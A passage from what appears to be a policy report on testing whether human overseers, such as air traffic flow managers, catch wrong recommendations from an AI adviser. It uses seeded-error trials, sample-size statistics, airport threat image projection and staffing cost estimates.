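| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes | Not explicitly; the overseer must be able to detect anomalies, but there is no set test |
| European rules on changes to air traffic systems | Depends on the system | Yes, if the safety argument relies on people catching errors |
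| White House memorandum on high-impact AI | Yes | Possibly, through the assessment of operators |
| FAA safety management system | Depends on the system | Yes, if human review is one of the safeguards |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety | Keeps responsibility with people | No |

The two rules that come closest to requiring evidence are general safety procedures that apply whether or not a system uses AI. Both call for evidence only if the organisation states openly that it relies on people to catch errors. A regulator could close this gap by asking every applicant what happens when the system's advice is wrong and who is expected to notice. An applicant that names a person would then have to supply results on error detection, for example from a trial with deliberately planted errors.

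### What controllers' organisations want

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the American controllers' union, has described SMART as a tool for planning ahead. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* (2026). He and the FAA agree on who is responsible for separation. But he said this two months before the contract and five months before the launch, so he was not judging how the FAA tested the tool or trained people to use it. The lawmakers asked separately whether the agency had consulted the union and complied with labour agreements.

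The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, has a long-standing policy that controllers must keep overall control of the system, and that safeguards must keep them active rather than passive users of automation. The safeguards address a risk that most of the rules leave out, which is that a controller with complete authority can still lose track of heavy traffic by only monitoring it.

Still, a policy that controllers must be active does not show how well they detect errors. Data controllers in the FAA's experiment with a conflict detection tool were busy throughout, so they had less time to watch the radar. The federation's policy would need the same kind of test as the regulators' rules.

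IFATCA also holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. This ties responsibility to the ability to detect an error, and the same principle could apply to the local managers who decide on SMART's recommendations. If a manager can decline a recommendation but cannot see the forecast behind it, the FAA would have a weak case for blaming the manager when the forecast is wrong.

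## How can an organisation test whether its overseers would catch a bad recommendation?

Ordinary work seldom shows whether reviewers would catch a wrong recommendation. Suppose a language model proposes delays and new routes to a traffic flow manager, who reviews 10,000 recommendations a year, or about 45 each working day, and catches 70 percent of the wrong ones.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
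|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a year | 7 a year | 3 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in about 14 years | 1 in about 33 years |

One error in ten years gives almost no evidence of how well the manager checks, and even ten errors a year give only a rough idea. A manager who catches half of all errors will catch at least seven out of ten in about one year in six. Somebody also has to find out about the errors the manager missed, or the organisation can't work out what share were caught.

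Researchers have the same problem when they wait for an AI system to make mistakes on its own. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in only 120 of them. Even that error rate is 23 times that of the worse adviser in the example.

*From authoring to editing*, a paper on trainee doctors who use AI to draft clinical notes, says a reviewer can be relied on only if they are competent at reviewing and actually do the review. It finds that published evidence on these tools establishes neither. An organisation can test competence with seeded errors, but it also needs records of everyday work to see whether reviewers do the checks.

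### Measuring people before the adviser arrives

An organisation should run the first test before it introduces the AI adviser, because people may search less thoroughly once they have one, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors. Managers work through past cases alone, and assessors score their decisions as a baseline for later tests.

The test set needs difficult cases from the organisation's own history, because a random selection is likely to miss them. If a manager working alone makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 200, a random set of 60 will usually contain no such case. The set also needs enough ordinary cases to keep people from expecting trouble every time.

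This baseline can change whether the adviser seems worth having. Over 10,000 cases a year, a manager who makes one dangerous mistake in 200 cases without the adviser makes 50. If the adviser is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the manager catches 70 percent of its errors, three get through each year, as long as the manager does not replace good advice with something dangerous. The adviser would be well worth having even though the manager is a mediocre safeguard.

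### Planting errors in a simulation

The next step is to mix deliberate errors with correct recommendations in a simulation. The errors should be of different kinds, because someone who spots absurd advice may miss a plausible mistake. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, used near-misses, overly broad answers and irrelevant ones. For the traffic flow manager, a near-miss might be a route that avoids the storm but overloads the next sector.

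The test set should also include omissions, such as a plan that ignores a closed runway. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

Recent experiments suggest that many overseers would miss bad recommendations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 percent of these defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the second. The improvement may be due to the feedback, practice or both, since nobody did the second round without feedback.

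In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the smallest errors and 55 percent of the largest. Across the programming tasks, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 to 75 percent. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisation also reports what kinds of errors it planted.

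An organisation would make its overseers look far more reliable than they are if it calculated their miss rate over all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so 7 percent is not the share of wrong advice that the experts followed.

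Asking overseers how sure they are doesn't help much. In 79 percent of the cases where Dissanayake's participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Speed can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

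### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the manager catches all 60 errors in a test. If the manager's true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent, and it would be lower still if the miss rate were higher. The result therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent at the same confidence level takes about 300 errors without a miss.

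*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication estimate its highest plausible rate as about 3 divided by the number of cases they have done.

| Seeded errors | Highest plausible miss rate if the manager misses none | Margin of error if the manager catches about 70% |
|---|---|---|
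| 20 | 14% | ±20 percentage points |
| 60 | 5% | ±12 points |
| 100 | 3% | ±9 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±5 points |

A single miss in 60 raises the highest plausible rate to nearly 8 percent.

The organisation should choose the standard from the harm it can tolerate. If there are ten errors a year and it can accept one getting through, the manager must catch 90 percent. The manager could show this by catching 29 errors in a row or by missing no more than two out of 61. But a manager whose true rate is 95 percent would fail the second test about six times in ten through bad luck. A short test is therefore a poor basis for removing someone from the job.

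An organisation can divide the trials among a team. If 20 managers face 15 errors each and miss none, the 300 trials show that the team's average miss rate is probably below 1 percent for errors of this kind. The result is much weaker evidence about any one manager, since a person who misses one error in ten still has about a one-in-five chance of catching all 15. The errors must also differ substantially from one another, because 300 versions of the same overloaded sector would mostly test whether people have learned to look for overloaded sectors.

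### Why a test that people expect is too easy

People in a test expect trouble, and they also meet far more errors than they would at work. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part were wrong. The review warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The traffic flow manager would see at most one error in 1,000 recommendations, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

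The alertness that follows an obvious failure may also fade quickly. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failure the checks had revealed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that frequent errors in a session keep people alert.

Reviewers can do well when errors are common. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This result is a poor guide to how well reviewers would catch errors from a tool that is almost always right.

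A failed simulation is stronger evidence than a passed one, because managers who miss half of the errors when they are looking for them are unlikely to do better during routine work. The exception is a test whose errors are harder to spot than real ones, which can easily happen when clever colleagues write them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks. An organisation can reduce this problem by basing its test errors on mistakes that its own adviser has made.

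### Fake weapons in real baggage

Airport security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage hardly ever see a bomb, so for years airports have tested them during live work with software that adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags. These officers search for objects rather than judge a machine's advice, but in both jobs it is hard to stay alert for something rare.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The software added a fake item to 2.9 percent of bags. When officers pressed a button to report a suspicious item, they learned immediately whether it was fake. If it was, they inspected the same bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that if an officer misses the fake, a message reveals it after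 a set time.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers caught 79 percent of 1,184 such items in baggage, a smaller share than they caught of the fake images. Officers who scored better on the fake images also did better in these covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But they overestimate how many real weapons officers would find.

Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 officers rate 600 images from an airport where the usual catch rate was 88 percent. About a third looked wrong, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse or passing through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65 percent when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it had added the weapon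 to a bag. Planted recommendations could have similar flaws. If they have two sentences and the real adviser always writes three, managers will learn to recognise them by their length.

In Buser and colleagues' study, a score was usable when roughly 70 percent of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences in skill. This took about 100 images per officer while the images were hard enough, and 125 on average over the four years. The higher standard they recommend when a score has consequences for the officer took 214 on average. The number of images needed rose as catch rates improved, because when almost everyone passes, there is little difference between the scores of good officers and very good ones. Airports can prevent this by replacing the easiest images.

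At many European airports, officers who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they inspect baggage again. But the system at this airport could not count false alarms properly, so an organisation that copied it exactly would give top marks to an overseer who rejected every recommendation.

### Seeding live recommendations

Sixty seeded errors a year would be 0.6 percent of the manager's 10,000 recommendations, and 300 would be 3 percent, almost the airport's rate. With ten natural errors a year, 300 seeded ones would make wrong advice 31 times as common. This may keep the manager more alert, which is one reason airports do it. It also means the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues.

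Planting a dangerous recommendation in live work requires safeguards:

- The software blocks every seeded recommendation, so that accepting one cannot affect a flight. It then reveals the test and shows the genuine recommendation.
- A supervisor knows which recommendations are fake and can stop the seeding when a storm or a staff shortage makes the work difficult.
- Seeding is limited to decisions that can wait. A controller with 15 seconds to judge a resolution advisory should meet false ones only in a simulator.
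- Managers know that seeding takes place but not when, and they treat every suspicious recommendation as real until the software reveals otherwise.
- Staff remove the seeded cases from any data they use for planning or for training the adviser.

These safeguards can also go wrong. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who learn that a bag contains no fake item may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all. Similarly, when a genuine recommendation replaces a seeded one, a manager may approve it without checking whether it is wrong too. People may also stop reporting doubts if a low score gets them into trouble. At the airport, the quality control team discussed the result of each covert test with the officers involved.

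### Recording why people accept or reject advice

Seeded errors show only whether overseers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Records of everyday decisions can reveal other kinds, but these are hard to find among the many rejections of correct recommendations. Suppose the manager performed like the experts who caught 44 percent of errors and objected to 10 percent of correct ratings. In a year the manager would reject about 1,000 correct recommendations and four or five wrong ones, so fewer than one rejection in 200 would stop an error.

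Checking a random sample of accepted recommendations would find few of the errors that overseers missed. If about 9,000 accepted recommendations contain three errors, a sample of 100 has only about a 3 percent chance of including one. Reviewers should instead pick cases where something later went wrong, where a second model gives a different answer or where the manager had doubts.

Organisations need to record doubts separately from decisions because people don't always act on their doubts. The experts who reviewed the video ratings often disagreed with a planted error but rarely changed their own rating, so a record of only the final ratings would have left out much of what they noticed.

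For a small share of cases, the manager could also write down a decision before seeing the advice. Chanda and colleagues used this design and found that doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's correct answer 64.3 percent of the time. They also calculated how often doctors who were right at first resisted the model's wrong answer. Training that makes people more sceptical could lead them to resist wrong advice more often but accept correct advice less often.

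Recording who found each error also helps. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes logs of who introduced, noticed and fixed every mistake in a team of AI agents and a person. In three experiments, the person noticed between 12 and 26 percent of the errors made by one group of agents. Without such a log, an organisation might credit its overseers with catching errors that other software caught.

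Long forms discourage reporting. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians could report four types of error in AI-drafted notes and rate the possible harm from 0 to 5. They evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7 percent. If people choose which cases to report, those cases may be quite different from the rest. A menu of four or five reasons that takes a few seconds to complete, with a longer form for randomly chosen cases, would probably give more representative results.

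### Working without the adviser, and testing again after updates

Rehearsals without the adviser show whether managers can still do the work themselves. If the rehearsals use the same kinds of cases as the first test, the organisation can compare the scores and look for skill decay. Some rehearsals should take place in a simulator and begin without warning at a busy time, so that managers also have to work out what the adviser had already arranged.

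The organisation also has to repeat its tests after each update, since a new version may make different mistakes. *EduPanel* tested its system with models from two companies and found that their average error, compared with human ratings, was almost the same. But one model's ratings of what the videos showed tended to be too high, while the other's had no such overall bias.

The amount of checking needed can change too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. For 10,000 recommendations a year, that would be 960 extra reviews.

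After each update, the organisation can run the new model on stored cases without involving any managers. If the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as before, a short test with people may be enough. If it makes new kinds, the organisation should use those as the next seeded errors.

### What counts as a pass, and what follows from a failure

An organisation should set its criteria before it sees the results. A reasonable set would allow it to count the manager as a safeguard only if all of these are true:

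- The catch rate, even at the low end of its margin of error, keeps the number of errors that get through within the agreed limit. This applies to each serious kind of error, including omissions.
- The result holds for errors planted in live work.
- The manager accepts most correct advice.
- The manager can still solve typical cases alone.
- Records show that the manager spends enough time on recommendations to check them.

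If the manager fails, the organisation has several options, which the table applies to the adviser that makes ten errors a year. The changes in catch rate are invented, except for the 87 percent.

| Response | Effect in the example | Errors that get through each year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Manager catches 70% | 3 |
| Slower introduction | Adviser makes only 1,000 recommendations in the first year | 0.3 |
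| Fewer recommendations per person | Two managers share the work and catch 85% | 1.5 |
| Independent automated check | Software catches 50% to 87% of the errors that the manager misses | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| No longer counting the manager as a safeguard | The safety case assumes that the manager catches nothing | 10 |

A slower introduction limits the harm while people practise with feedback. It won't help if the task itself is too hard to check. In that case, managers need better information.

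Giving each person fewer recommendations to check should help if they miss errors because they are rushed or tired. CASRA, a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport officers became worse at detecting fake threats after ten minutes when workload was high (CASRA, 2018). The organisation should still repeat the test, since a manager with half as many recommendations may not spend the extra time checking them.

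Automated checks can catch many faults. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. Software with fixed rules found 71 percent of the faults, a majority vote among language models found 87 percent, and the two together found 97 percent. If their misses had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 96 percent, so the two methods complemented each other well.

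Some errors escape every check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which people also find difficult to spot. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a check that raises many of them would add to the manager's work. The organisation should also try the check on errors its own managers missed, because the software may miss them too.

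Some evidence suggests that such a check helps the decision-maker. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured rating of each recommendation based on three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show which of the two additions made the difference.

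When nothing else works, the last option, to stop relying on the manager's review in the safety case, is the most honest. The manager may still review recommendations and will probably stop some errors. But the organisation must then show that ten errors a year are tolerable, add a barrier such as a fixed limit on the traffic in each sector, or not use the adviser for decisions where an error would be dangerous.

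### The cost in staff time

Suppose a team of 20 managers runs the whole programme and needs three minutes to review a recommendation. The figures in this example are rough assumptions. For comparison, clinicians in a simulation cited by *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note drafted by AI.

| Activity in the first year | Assumption | Hours for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Test without the adviser | 60 cases each, 10 minutes per case | 200 |
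| Writing and checking seeded errors | 75 errors, 80 minutes per error | 100 |
| Simulation | 15 errors among 150 cases each | 150 |
| Live seeding | 60 errors each | 60 |
| Reviewing recorded decisions | 100 per manager, 10 minutes per decision | 333 |
| Rehearsals without the adviser | Four half-days each | 320 |
| **Total** | | **1,163** |

That is about three-quarters of one full-time job, or less than 4 percent of the team's working time. Live seeding takes far less time per error than simulation, because the managers would have reviewed the correct recommendations anyway. A simulation that showed each manager 300 errors, with nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, would take 150 hours per person, or about a month of full-time work.

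Retesting after updates could take the most time. Repeating the simulation with 15 new errors takes about 170 hours, so four new versions a year would add about 680 hours. An organisation that cannot spare this time could skip the updates it does not need and ask its supplier to keep one version available for longer.
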